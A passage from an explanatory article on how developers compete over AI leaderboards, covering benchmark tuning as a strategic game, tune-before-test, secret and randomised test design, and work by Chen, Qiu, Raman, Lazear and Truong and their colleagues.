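A developer who wants a high win rate will build the all-round model, although users would gain far more from the specialist. Users would switch to the specialist for the first task and keep the old model for the second. The win rate barely reflects this larger gain, because beating the old model by 7 points is worth little more to the developer than beating it by 3. Under weighted win rate, the specialist is the better choice for the developer too.

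The pressure towards all-round models applies only to strong entrants. If the new developer had a total of 8 to divide, a model worth 4 on each task would win 27% of the time, while one worth 8 on one task and 0 on the other would win 48%, so even a developer who cares only about win rate would specialise. Donahue and Raghavan prove that entrants with a high enough total will spread their effort so that they win equally often on every task, and that in those cases weighted win rate leaves users better off.

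An improvement to a model can also hurt users. Suppose one model is worth 5 on a task and a developer improves a rival from 1 to 4. Users then pick the rival 27% of the time instead of 2%, which raises the developer's win rate but lowers the average value users receive from 4.9 to 4.7.

To use weighted win rate, a leaderboard's operators would have to ask visitors which answer they prefer and how good each answer is, for example on a scale from 1 to 10. This could make gaming more attractive. A developer who trains a model to impress visitors without helping them would win more comparisons and get higher ratings, and both would raise the model's score. Donahue and Raghavan's model leaves this out because it treats the value of an answer as always real rather than apparent.

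In their model, an entrant can also put value into any task equally easily. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, developers can differ in what they are good at, and those who compete for win rate may still specialise. The paper also examines Chatbot Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. After adjusting for each developer's overall strength, the researchers found that 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. Cohere, for example, did consistently better in creative writing than its overall strength would suggest. These specialisms grew at first and then shrank, but the models did not all converge on one profile. Competition for win rate has therefore not made leading models interchangeable so far, though they might have specialised more under a different rule.

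## What happens when developers compete for rank?

A developer who competes for rank has a reason to tune whenever a higher place is worth more than the effort of overtaking the next model. The overtaken developer then has a reason to respond, so the competition may never settle. Chen and colleagues prove this for leaderboards, and they show that a designer can remove the incentive to tune by giving every model enough of the same practice before scoring. Competition has better results in two other theories, one in which contestants can improve their models as well as tune them, and one in which a gradually rising reward replaces rank.

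### A game between developers

Chen and colleagues number the developers so that their models' latent qualities satisfy θ₁ > θ₂ > … > θₙ. The developers know all these qualities and the designer knows none of them. Each developer chooses an effort e, which goes entirely into training on the test task, and the model then scores v(θ, e), a number between 0 and 1. The model in rank r earns its developer a reward R_r, and a higher rank never earns less than a lower one. The developer's payoff is

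R_r − c(e)

where c(e) is the cost of the effort. Zero effort costs nothing, and each further unit costs at least as much as the one before. All developers choose at the same time. The designer wants every model in its right place, and a ranking with one pair swapped counts as a failure.

Effort changes the score but never the quality, so all tuning in this model is gaming. The results rest on three assumptions about v:

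1. With equal effort, the better model scores higher.
2. More effort never lowers a score, but the gains don't grow, and the score approaches a ceiling.
3. The weaker model's handicap doesn't shrink at higher scores. If it needs 100 more training steps than the stronger model to reach 86%, it needs at least 100 more to reach 88%.

### When the competition settles

In any pure Nash equilibrium, where no developer randomises, the models rank by quality. Suppose instead that a weaker model finished ahead of a stronger one. By the third assumption, the stronger model's developer could catch up with no more extra effort than the weaker model's developer is spending to stay ahead. If the higher place is worth that effort to either developer, it is worth it to both, so at least one of them would gain by changing its effort, and this can't be an equilibrium.

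Nobody tunes in such an equilibrium either. The developer in last place gets the same reward with or without effort, so it makes none. The developer one place higher is then safe without any effort, and the same reasoning continues to the top of the table. The only possible pure equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody tunes. Let e_r be the effort that the model in rank r would need to overtake the model directly above it if nobody else tuned. The equilibrium exists if and only if

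c(e_r) ≥ R_(r−1) − R_r

for every rank r from 2 to n. If overtaking costs less than the reward gap anywhere in the table, there is no pure equilibrium.

The designer doesn't need to worry separately about a developer who jumps several places at once, even though a longer jump earns more. Chen and colleagues justify this by saying that a longer jump takes more effort. That isn't quite enough, but their assumptions supply the missing step. The weaker model's handicap doesn't shrink at higher scores, so a jump of two places takes at least as much effort as the two separate overtakings combined. Each further unit of effort is also at least as burdensome as the one before, so the total burden of the jump is at least that of the two overtakings combined. If neither overtaking is worthwhile for the developer, the jump isn't either.

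Suppose again that two models have qualities of 70 and 72, that each point added by tuning costs 1, and that first place is worth 5 more than second. The weaker model's developer can overtake for slightly more than 2. If both developers could keep revising their choices, the stronger model's developer would respond by tuning too, and they would keep overtaking each other until the scores approached 75. The weaker model's developer would then have to spend more than 5 to get ahead, so it would stop tuning. The other developer could then stop too, and the weaker model could again overtake for slightly more than 2. If first place were worth only 1.5 more than second, the weaker model's developer would not start tuning, because overtaking would cost more than it gained.

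In one passage, the paper attributes the instability to rewards that are "sufficiently flat". The theorem implies the opposite, since nobody would gain by overtaking if all places earned the same reward. The table shows three ways to divide a total reward of 15 among five developers, when overtaking a neighbour always takes effort equivalent to 2 units of reward.

| Rewards for ranks 1 to 5 | Largest gap between neighbours | Is there a pure equilibrium? |
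|---|---|---|
| 15, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 15 | No |
| 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 5 | No |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | Yes |

The competition is unstable when scores differ little but rewards differ a lot. Chen and colleagues expect close scores on old benchmarks where the best models perform almost equally well, and on very hard new ones where all models do badly.

### Competition without a pure equilibrium

In the summary of their ICML 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues write that for current benchmarks "no Nash equilibrium between model developers exists". This claim is broader than the theorem in two ways. The theorem depends on a condition on the reward gaps, which the researchers did not measure for any real leaderboard. It also covers only pure equilibria, and developers who randomise can reach an equilibrium even when no pure one exists.

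The example with a prize of 5 has such an equilibrium. Each developer has a 40% chance of not tuning. Otherwise it picks a final score at random between 72 and 75, with every value equally likely. To reach 74, the weaker model's developer spends 4 and wins 80% of the time, which is worth 4 on average, so it breaks even. It also breaks even at any other score in the range, or by not tuning. The stronger model's developer spends only 2 to reach 74 and also wins 80% of the time, so it gains 2 on average. It gains the same amount without tuning, because its rival doesn't tune 40% of the time. Neither developer can do better by changing its plan.

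In this equilibrium the weaker model finishes first 42% of the time, so the result that a settled competition ranks models correctly doesn't extend to randomised tuning. The leaderboard's order would look plausible but be little more reliable than a coin toss. Together, the two developers would spend 3 on average for a prize worth 5.

### The same practice for every model

Chen and colleagues' remedy is tune-before-test. The designer commits to giving every model the same Δ training steps, and developers then decide whether to add more of their own. Under the third assumption, this shared training never makes overtaking easier, and it makes overtaking harder if the weaker model's handicap grows with the score, because both models start from a point where further gains take more training. Once Δ is large enough that the effort of overtaking is at least as great as the reward gap at every rank,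 there is an equilibrium in which developers add no tuning of their own, and it persists at any larger Δ. The shared training uses some of the designer's resources for each model, so the best choice is the smallest Δ that sustains this equilibrium.

The remedy depends on how scores respond to training. In the example above, each point always took one unit of effort, so shared practice would have raised both scores and left the incentive unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore measured this response in a case study of five Qwen2.5 models with half a billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on Winogrande, a test in which a model must work out which noun a pronoun refers to, for 3,000 steps of eight examples each. They then fitted a curve to each model's scores and calculated how much more training it would take to swap any two neighbours in the ranking.

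Without shared practice, 18 extra steps were enough. After 500 shared steps, the 7-billion-parameter model would have needed 5,890 more to match the 14-billion-parameter model's 91.0%. After 3,000 shared steps, changing any rank would have taken at least 384,668 steps.

The last number is an extrapolation, since the researchers saw only the first 3,000 steps of each curve. At eight examples per step, it comes to about 3.1 million examples. In an academic study, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained each of their 56 models on 1.8 million mathematics examples, counting repeats, so a large company could afford 3.1 million for models of this size if first place were valuable enough. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the true number would still be far more than 18 steps.

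Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), who proposed the protocol in *Train-before-test harmonizes language model rankings*, studied a wider range of tests. According to Chen and colleagues, they found that rankings of untuned models often conflict, even between tests of similar skills, but that rankings agreed across many benchmarks once every model had had the same practice. A single general factor then accounted for most of the differences in score. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result with another method of practice. After that practice, model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, became much more alike, and rankings that already agreed stayed as they were.

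One would expect this agreement if unequal preparation had been distorting the rankings. It doesn't prove that the new order is right, because heavy practice could also bring out a shared trait that users care about less, such as how easily a model learns from fine-tuning. The earlier experiment, which gave practice to copies of older models, is more direct evidence that unequal preparation distorted the rankings.

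### How much practice is enough

Chen and colleagues also estimate how few steps a designer could get away with. They describe a model's learning curve with the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β·log(1 + e)

where p is the position of the score between the lowest and highest values that the model can reach (0 at the bottom, 1 at the top). The constant α gives the starting level and β shows how quickly the model benefits from training.

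Suppose the stronger model has α₁ and β₁, the weaker one has α₂ and β₂, and both have the same lowest and highest scores. After Δ shared steps, the weaker model needs x more steps to draw level, where

α₂ + β₂·log(1 + Δ + x) = α₁ + β₁·log(1 + Δ)

Let γ = β₂/β₁, which is below 1 if the stronger model learns faster. Solving for the total number of steps gives

1 + Δ + x = K·(1 + Δ)^(1/γ), with K = exp((α₁ − α₂)/β₂)

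Without shared practice, Δ is 0 and x is the original overtaking effort e₀, so K must equal 1 + e₀. The effort needed after Δ shared steps is therefore

x = (1 + e₀)·(1 + Δ)^(1/γ) − (1 + Δ)

Chen and colleagues estimate e₀ = 13.7 and γ = 0.33 for the pair of Qwen models they consider hardest to stabilise. The table shows the result for that pair and for an otherwise identical pair in which both models learn equally fast.

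| Shared steps Δ | Extra steps to overtake if γ = 0.33 | Extra steps to overtake if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 118 | 27 |
| 3 | 977 | 55 |
| 4 | 1,924 | 69 |
| 10 | 21,000 | 151 |

If the higher rank is worth as much as 1,000 training steps, the formula gives a Δ slightly above 3, so the designer would need four whole steps. Chen and colleagues also get about 4, but they use a shortcut, (1,000/13.7)^0.33, meant to give only the order of magnitude.

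This number differs from the 3,000 steps in the Winogrande experiment because the two calculations measure different things. The first gives the amount of practice that would make overtaking unprofitable for a given reward. The second gives the effort that overtaking would require after 3,000 steps of practice, whatever the reward. A designer who knew that a place was worth only 1,000 steps could stop the practice long before 3,000.

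However, four steps should not be taken as a recommendation. For the same pair, the formula predicts that overtaking after 3,000 shared steps would take about 500 billion additional steps, while the lowest figure for any pair from the fitted curves is 384,668. Either a different pair is the easiest to reorder by then, or the simplified formula fails after that many steps. If a different pair is the easiest and the formula holds for it, the designer would need between 7 and 30 shared steps to offset a reward worth 1,000. That is still very little training, but it would mean that the pair with γ = 0.33 was not the hardest to stabilise.

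The estimate is also sensitive to γ. If the two models learned equally fast, the designer would need 72 shared steps instead of about 3. For a place worth a million steps, the designer would need 73,000 instead of 38. The Qwen models differ greatly in size, which may be why the larger one learned so much faster. Rival companies' leading models are likely to be more alike, so a designer should plan for a γ much nearer to 1.

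### What tune-before-test leaves open

The experiment uses a model's size as a proxy for its quality and covers a single family, whose members presumably had similar earlier training, so the researchers could compare learning curves without knowing how much relevant training each model had already received. They repeated the measurements on eight other benchmarks, where the assumptions largely held, with a few anomalies. On HellaSwag, a smaller model could not have caught up with a larger one however much further training it received, so a developer would have had nothing to gain from tuning. Chen and colleagues consider such a gap unlikely among real competitors, whose models are closer in quality.

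The theory also assumes that all developers have the same cost of effort. Chen and colleagues show that a game with different costs is equivalent to one with equal costs if one redefines how effort translates into scores. But the three assumptions must then hold for the redefined scores, and they may not if the weaker model's developer has a lower cost of tuning. In the example with a prize of 5, suppose that developer's cost is 0.5 per point while its rival's is still 1. In the randomised equilibrium, the weaker model then finishes first 75% of the time instead of 42%. The benchmark designer usually doesn't know these costs.

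The designer has to fine-tune every model, which is difficult in practice. Many companies offer their best models only through their own servers, so the designer would need their cooperation or would have to rely on whatever fine-tuning service they sell. The designer also needs suitable training material for each benchmark. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* removes the need for this material by adapting each model through reinforcement learning as it takes the test, though somebody must still be able to change the model. The paper checks its results on held-out questions, because a model trained during a test could simply adapt to the questions it was trained on.

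Scores after shared practice also don't measure how a model performs as delivered, so some customers will need the untuned scores as well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can blur the difference between a model's general ability and how well it adapts during evaluation. If a single factor explains most of the scores after practice, a customer looking for a specialist model may learn less from them than from the untuned scores.

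### When contestants can also improve their models

*On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026), also circulated as *Performance Manipulation*, studies contestants who can either improve a model or tune it. The first is creative effort, which produces methods useful beyond the contest, and the second is mechanistic effort, which raises the score on the contest's own task, for example by trying many settings of a standard method. The paper's example is the ImageNet Challenge, an annual image recognition competition. Some teams placed well by resizing pictures and adjusting known methods, but the deep neural network that won in 2012 reached 85% accuracy, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up, and changed the field.

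In Qiu and colleagues' model, each contestant has an ability that only they know. Mechanistic effort raises everyone's expected score by the same amount, while creative effort raises it more for more able contestants. The final score also depends on luck. Contestants receive a prize for their rank and also benefit from the score itself, for example through a better reputation. The researchers prove that this game has a pure equilibrium in which more able contestants reach higher expected scores.

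In this model, a contestant is benchmark hacking if they do more mechanistic and less creative work than they would without rivals. In equilibrium, the contestants who hack are exactly those below a certain ability. If the prizes become more skewed, meaning larger prize gaps between neighbouring ranks throughout the table, weaker contestants do more mechanistic work and abler ones do more creative work.

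To see why in a simpler case, suppose a unit of mechanistic effort adds 2 points for anybody, while a unit of creative effort adds 1 point for a weak contestant and 3 for an able one. Each will choose whichever adds more, so a bigger prize leads the weak contestant to do more tuning and the able one to do more creative work. The organiser mainly wants a good winning model, which will usually come from the able contestant, so Qiu and colleagues recommend concentrating the prizes at the top.

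This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who trace the problem to large reward gaps. The results differ mainly because developers in Chen and colleagues' theory can't improve their models, so a larger reward only leads to more tuning, whereas Qiu and colleagues' able contestants respond to it with better methods. The goals also differ. Qiu and colleagues' organiser doesn't mind if weak contestants waste their time, as long as the winning model is good, but Chen and colleagues' designer counts the ranking as a failure if even one pair is in the wrong order.

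Luck explains why one game has a pure equilibrium and the other may not. When scores are exact, any lead, however small, secures the entire reward for the higher place, so developers always have a reason to edge ahead. When scores contain luck, a small lead only makes the higher place slightly more likely. Chen and colleagues say their results also apply to noisy tests if the scores are read as expected values. That would be right if leaderboards ranked expected values, but *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that public leaderboards rank noisy estimates, so the order itself is uncertain.

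Suppose we add luck to the example with a prize of 5 and a cost of 1 per point, so that the difference between the two scores has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A further point of tuning then raises a developer's chance of first place by at most 0.4/2.5, or 16 percentage points. That increase is worth at most 0.8, but the point costs 1, so neither developer tunes. The better model finishes first 79% of the time, compared with 58% on the exact test. An inexact test can therefore produce a better ranking than an exact one, if the luck removes more error by discouraging gaming than it adds.

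Which theory suits AI benchmarks better depends on the time span. In the last weeks before a release, a developer can't do much to improve a model's quality but can still tune it to the benchmark, as Chen and colleagues assume. Over a year or two, the developer also decides how to build its next model, and a large reward for first place may encourage better research. A prominent leaderboard could improve the next generation of models while making the current ones harder to compare.

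Qiu and colleagues tested their predictions on data from Kaggle contests, sorting contestants into five types by ability. They couldn't observe creative and mechanistic effort, so they inferred them from how each contestant's scores changed over time. They took a steady rise as a sign of creative work and ups and downs as a sign of mechanistic work. More able types showed steadier rises, as the theory predicts. But this is weak evidence about creativity, because someone who patiently searches through settings and keeps the best ones could also produce a steady rise.

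Their evidence on prizes is weaker still. They didn't know how the money was divided, so they classed a contest as skewed if it had three prizes or fewer. Their statistical model also includes a separate constant for every contest, which absorbs any effect the prizes have on all entrants alike. The data can therefore show whether contestants of different ability respond differently to the prizes, but not the prizes' overall effect. Having few prizes went with a larger increase in steadiness among abler contestants, which fits the theory. But more total prize money went with a slightly larger increase among weaker ones.

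The theory also covers tools that automate mechanistic work. When these tools are limited, more able contestants still do some creative work, and their scores set them apart. If the tools become powerful enough, everyone relies on them, any given score takes everyone the same effort, and evaluators can no longer tell from the scores who is more able. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evaluators should then set tasks that depend on judgement, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar system. For AI benchmarks, the corresponding risk is that easy automatic tuning makes scores converge even though the models differ in quality.

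### When the reward rises gradually

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen assume that developers care about their win rate instead of their rank. Each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, such as mathematics and creative writing. Its payoff is

(average over rivals of Σ w_k·σ(θ_k − θ′_k)) − c(total investment)

Here θ_k is the model's level in capability k, θ′_k is the rival's, and w_k is the weight of that capability. The function σ turns the difference into a chance of winning, as the Bradley-Terry model does. A developer who moves from just behind a rival to just ahead raises this chance from slightly below 50% to slightly above it, so overtaking the rival brings no jump in reward.

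Raman and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists if the returns to investment diminish fast enough compared with the curvature of σ. Suppose there is one capability, and an investment of x raises it to a·log(1 + x). With the Bradley-Terry formula, their condition becomes a ≤ 1. On Chatbot Arena's rating scale, the condition holds if each doubling of 1 + x adds at most about 120 points. If returns diminish more slowly, a pure equilibrium may not exist even with this smoother reward.

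The equilibrium can also preserve differences between developers. In one of their examples, two developers compete in two equally weighted categories. The first developer's investment is four times as productive in category 1 as in category 2, and the reverse is true of the second developer. Investment costs 1/18 per unit, and each developer invests one unit in its stronger category and nothing in the other. Neither would gain by investing slightly more, because the return per unit would be 1/18 in the stronger category, which just matches the cost, and 1/36 in the weaker one. Each developer wins two thirds of the comparisons in its stronger category and one third in the other.

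In this model, all investment produces real capability, so the equilibrium doesn't show that ratings reflect real capability in practice. The same equations would describe a developer that invested in pleasing voters without helping them. The result shows that competition can be stable, but not whether the winner is the best AI model.

Raman and colleagues checked ratings from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) for the patterns their theory describes. For each additional 10 points a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release improved by 4.8 more points in that category. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to measure. Some catching up would appear without effort, since a rating that is low by bad luck tends to rise the next time, but the researchers' checks suggest this doesn't explain the whole effect. It isn't possible to tell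 from the ratings whether developers caught up by improving their models or by tuning them to the Arena.

The leading models' ratings have also moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place fell by 53%, and the gap between first and fiftieth fell by 66%. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this probably means developers need less effort to overtake one another, which should make competition for rank less stable.

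The rewards may have become less concentrated over the same period. Raman and colleagues examined OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers in use there, which gives more weight to developers with more of the traffic, rose by a factor of 2.7. Models within 150 points of the Arena's leader handled 70% of the traffic. This suggests that customers care whether a model is near the front but may care less about its exact place. But OpenRouter carries only part of the world's traffic, and it chooses the model automatically for some requests. Its data also don't cover investors and journalists, who may care more about first place.

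A designer can't set these rewards but may influence them by how they present results. *SOTA or Luck?* recommends publishing a range of plausible ranks for each model and grouping models into tiers when the data can't separate them. Ranges show how uncertain a narrow lead is, which should reduce the reward for gaining one. Tiers do the same within each group, but the reward still jumps at the border between tiers, so a developer just below the top tier has as much reason to tune as one just below a pass mark.

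## Is it better to publish the test, hide it or draw it at random?

A benchmark designer should usually publish the scoring rule and the types of task, draw the actual questions at random from a large hidden pool, and keep adding new kinds of task to that pool. But if the designer can test only a few things, and preparing for them takes developers a lot of work, it is better to announce exactly what the test will cover. Pass marks are a separate case, because hiding them can cause more mistakes than gaming does.

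### What secrecy can and can't do

Keeping a test secret makes it harder for developers to tune to it, so publishing the test loses some protection. Björkegren and colleagues measured this kind of loss for a different kind of decision rule in a field experiment in Kenya.

Hardt and colleagues still consider secrecy an unreliable defence, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions the secret formula behind SCHUFA credit scores in Germany. A crowdsourced project collected data from the public to reconstruct it.

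Secrecy also makes a benchmark's faults harder to find, because outsiders who can't see the questions can't spot a wrong answer key or a task that has little to do with the ability being tested. And secrecy helps only if it applies to everyone. Branford and Kraft argue that OpenAI's arrangement with the makers of FrontierMath undermined the conditions for a trustworthy comparison.

A designer can draw a test at random without hiding it, by publishing every possible question and the chance that each will come up. Developers will still be unsure which questions to prepare for, but the designer will know exactly what they know about the test, which makes their response easier to predict.

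### When to announce what will be tested

The economist Edward Lazear studied the choice between announced and unannounced tests by comparing it to police patrols. Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road. A driver gains 1 from each mile of speeding, and the fine is 5. If the police keep their positions secret, the expected fine is 0.5 per mile, so the driver speeds everywhere. If they announce their positions, the driver slows down only on those 10 miles. But if the fine is 20, the expected fine under secrecy is 2 per mile, so the driver obeys the limit on the whole road and announcing the positions would be a mistake.

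Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, applies the same reasoning to exams. A subject has n items, and the exam asks about m of them. Learning an item costs V, and failing to know an item that comes up costs K. If the questions are secret, a student learns everything when V is below (m/n)K and nothing when it is above. If the teacher announces the questions, the student learns those m items as long as V is below K. Announcing is therefore better when

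(m/n)K < V < K

A teacher can also announce a list that is longer than the exam. Suppose m = 10, n = 100, K = 5 and V = 1. If the teacher says the ten questions will come from a list of 49 items, the student faces an expected loss of 5 × 10/49 = 1.02 for each item left unlearned. This is more than V, so the student learns all 49. The student would learn only 10 items if the teacher announced the exact questions, and none if the teacher announced nothing. Lazear notes that the California Highway Patrol did something similar on a holiday weekend in 2004, when it announced extra checks for drunk drivers along 250 miles of one motorway.

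In practice, some items are harder to learn than others. In Lazear's numerical example, there are 100 items and 10 questions, K is 0.5, and the cost of learning an item ranges from 0 to 1. The table shows how many items a student would learn under three distributions of that cost.

| Cost of learning | Items learned if the ten questions are announced | Items learned if anything may come up |
|---|---|---|
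| Mostly low | 7.5 | 9.75 |
| Spread evenly | 5 | 5 |
| Mostly high | 2.5 | 0.25 |

If the items' difficulty is evenly spread, the student learns five items whether the test is published or secret, but secrecy is slightly better because those five are then the easiest in the subject. Lazear uses the theory to explain why young children know which ten words will be in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may know only the general area of an exam.

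For AI benchmarks, an item corresponds to an ability, such as answering legal questions in Swahili. Lazear assumes that a student who prepares for an announced item really learns it. That is plausible if the designer announces a type of task, but not if the designer publishes the questions, because developers can then train on the answers. Lazear also notes that teachers who are already motivated need only a small expected penalty, which favours secrecy. Most developers will work on programming whatever the benchmark covers, because customers pay for it. A rare language is expensive to support and brings in little money, so a designer who wants developers to work on it should announce that it will be on the test.

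The designer can also change the announced area from one round to the next. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that the best policing strategy may include short, random periods of intense enforcement, and reports supporting evidence from Belgian traffic data.

### New questions and new formats

Even if the questions are new each year, teachers can coach pupils for a familiar format. *Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2011) cites reports that some teachers in Arizona assigned only maths problems in the format of the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. In two other districts, teachers stopped asking pupils to write their own texts and had them look for mistakes in prepared passages instead.

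School authorities could prevent this by changing the format every year, but they also want to compare this year's scores with last year's. To put two tests on a common scale, they usually need some questions that appear in both, and teachers can coach for those questions. Giving pupils one of several versions at random doesn't solve the problem for long. If they reuse the versions, teachers know in the second year that every pupil will get one of them.

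Barlevy and Neal propose rewarding teachers according to how their pupils rank. The authority compares each pupil with others who started the year at the same level in a similar class, and pays the teacher a bonus proportional to the share of them the pupil outscores. Since only the order of the scores matters, the authority can write a completely new test every year. It can then measure long-term progress with a separate test that has no consequences. Neal argues elsewhere that using a single test for both purposes tends to spoil both measurements.

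A benchmark designer has an advantage over a school authority, because an old model can take a new test. If last year's models are still available, the designer can run them on this year's questions and measure progress directly, without reusing any questions. Tune-before-test can help models that aren't used to the new format.

Barlevy and Neal acknowledge that their scheme does nothing to prevent outright cheating or the neglect of skills that the test leaves out. The scheme also works less well if teachers differ in ability and only they know by how much, because each then makes less effort than would be ideal. A larger bonus may help.

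### Making developers prepare for everything

A random test can lead developers to work on abilities that the designer has never thought of testing. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, show this with a game between a designer and a developer. There is a set F of all the tasks that matter to society, and each task f has a weight μ(f), which is its share of real use. The designer wants a high average score across all of F but knows only some of the tasks. The developer may know others, for example from private tests of its own. The game has three steps:

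1. The designer publishes a scoring rule and a procedure for choosing tasks.
2. The developer builds a model to maximise its expected score.
3. The designer chooses the tasks by the published procedure and scores the model.

Truong and colleagues prove that a procedure that always chooses the same known tasks cannot guarantee the best result for society when the designer doesn't know about some tasks. The developer maximises its score on the fixed set, and that score doesn't depend on the other tasks. There could therefore always be a missing task important enough, and different enough from the rest, to make the developer's choice a bad one. A fixed test may still work well if training for the published tasks also improves the missing ones.

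Now suppose the designer draws a single task at random from those it knows and doesn't reveal the list. The developer has to rely on its belief about what may come up, which gives weight π(f) to task f. Its best response is to maximise the average score weighted by π, so it works on every task it thinks might appear, including some the designer has never heard of.

How well this works depends on how close the developer's belief is to the weights that matter to society. Truong and colleagues measure the difference with the total variation distance,

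TV = ½ Σ |μ(f) − π(f)|

where the sum runs over all tasks. They prove that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most 4B·TV. B is the largest difference between any two possible models' scores on the same task.

For example, suppose that real use is 50% programming, 30% mathematics and 20% writing, while the developer expects 60%, 30% and 10%. The distance is ½(0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1, so the loss is at most 0.4B. If scores on a task can differ by up to 50 points, B is 50 and the loss is at most 20 points.

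The true limit is half as large. Replacing the developer's weights with society's moves a total weight of TV from some tasks to others. At worst, the developer's model is ahead of the best model by B on the tasks that lose weight and behind by B on those that gain it, so the comparison changes by at most 2B·TV. In the example, the loss can't exceed 10 points.

The result depends on the developer knowing something the designer doesn't, but thinking the designer may know it too. If a developer is sure that the test will contain only the usual programming and mathematics, drawing questions at random won't get the developer to work on anything else. The model also treats every higher score as a real improvement, so it shows how to discourage neglect of untested abilities but not gaming.

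Truong and colleagues recommend revealing less, while Lazear sometimes recommends revealing more. They make different assumptions about what happens to effort that a test doesn't attract. In Lazear's model, a student makes no effort if the expected penalty is too small. In Truong and colleagues' model, a developer always builds the best AI model it can and chooses only what it should be good at. This second assumption seems to fit a large company working on commercially valuable abilities, but it fits less well when the same company is deciding whether to work on something unprofitable.

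### What repeated tests give away

A score based on one task is too noisy to be useful, so the designer will want to draw several. The average score on k tasks has a standard deviation of about σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's scores across tasks, provided the pool is much larger than k. But the developer sees which tasks came up, and after a few rounds it can tell what the designer tends to ask.

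Suppose the developer starts with the right belief, μ, and gives it as much weight as |F| observations, where |F| is the number of tasks in F. After t rounds it has seen kt tasks. Its new belief is a mixture, with a share of kt/(kt + |F|) based on what it has seen and the rest on what it believed originally. The distance between the new belief and μ can't be larger than that share, so the loss is at most

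4B·kt/(kt + |F|)

Suppose F has 1,000 tasks, each round uses 20 of them, and σ = 10. The noise is then 10/√20, or about 2.2 points. After ten rounds, the developer has seen 200 tasks, and the bound is 4B × 200/1,200 = 0.67B. The table compares this with other values of k, and its last column uses the tighter limit of 2B·TV.

| Tasks per round | Noise in the score, in points | Bound on the loss after ten rounds | Tighter bound |
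|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.04B | 0.02B |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.19B | 0.10B |
| 20 | 2.2 | 0.67B | 0.33B |
| 50 | 1.4 | More than B | 0.67B |

No loss can be larger than B, so a bound above B is uninformative. With 20 tasks per round, the original bound reaches B after 17 rounds and the tighter one after 50. The actual loss may be much smaller than either bound, but it may also grow faster than the formula allows if the developer gives its original belief less weight. With a weight of 100 observations instead of 1,000, after ten rounds the developer would base two thirds of its belief on what it had seen.

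Noise of 2.2 points matters when models are close. If two models with qualities of 70 and 72 each get their own random draw, the better one scores higher only 74% of the time. Giving all models the same draw can make the ranking more reliable, because an unusually hard set of tasks then lowers every score.

### Adding tasks as the designer discovers them

To stop the loss from growing, the designer has to change what the test covers. In Truong and colleagues' model, the designer looks for neglected abilities before each round and moves a share ρ of the draws towards one of them. The more the test neglects an ability, the more likely the designer is to find it. The designer could find neglected abilities through users' complaints about failures, a review of which languages and skills the test covers, or a check of whether rankings change across subsets of tasks.

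These changes make the developer's old observations less useful. With 20 tasks per round and ρ = 0.1, the developer's useful knowledge never exceeds the equivalent of 20/0.1 = 200 observations, the number it would have after ten rounds of an unchanging test. The test also moves closer to what matters in real use. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind doesn't make old observations less useful, since the developer can still learn which kinds to expect.

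Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used the results of 48 models on 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question depends on eight underlying skills. They then built a pool of 400 tasks and assumed that the designer knew only 90 of them, which together required four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills.

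When the designer published its tasks, the result stayed well below the best possible, however many tasks it used. When the designer drew a task at random, the result came close to the best possible if the developer knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks, but not if the developer knew about only a few skills.

The researchers also simulated 200 rounds of testing. Without new kinds of task, the loss grew steadily, and it grew faster when the designer drew more tasks per round. With ρ at 0.1 or 0.2, the loss rose at first and then fell. It stayed below 0.01 in all these runs, while the models' usefulness ranged from about 0.25 to 0.55. This suggests the bound is very loose. However, only the questions' skill profiles came from real data, and the simulation doesn't show how actual developers respond to a hidden test.

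The paper also offers a formula for the best number of tasks per round, which minimises

σ²/k + k/(ρ|F| + k)

A designer shouldn't rely on the formula's answer, because it depends on the units of the scores. With |F| = 1,000, ρ = 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1, a σ of 0.1 gives a best k of about one. With the same scores in percentage points, σ is 10 and the best choice is as many tasks as possible. Truong and colleagues assume scores between 0 and 1, but that assumption also sets how much noise matters relative to neglect, which the designer should judge directly.

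### Hiding or randomising a pass mark

In strategic classification, hiding the rule often makes decisions worse. Ghalme and colleagues study a designer who chooses a rule assuming that everyone will respond to it correctly, and then keeps it secret. The people being classified estimate the rule from other people's results and respond to their estimate. The "price of opacity" is the share of wrong decisions when the rule is secret minus the share when it is public.

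Hiding the mark can lead an agency to reject good models. In the earlier example, the agency published a mark of 80 to enforce a true standard of 70. Passing was worth 2 and each point cost 0.2, so developers would add up to 10 points. Suppose the agency now hides the mark and developers think it is 78. Developers with models between 68 and 78 tune them to exactly 78 and fail. Those with models between 78 and 80 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and fail too. The agency therefore rejects every model between 70 and 80, although all of them meet the true standard.

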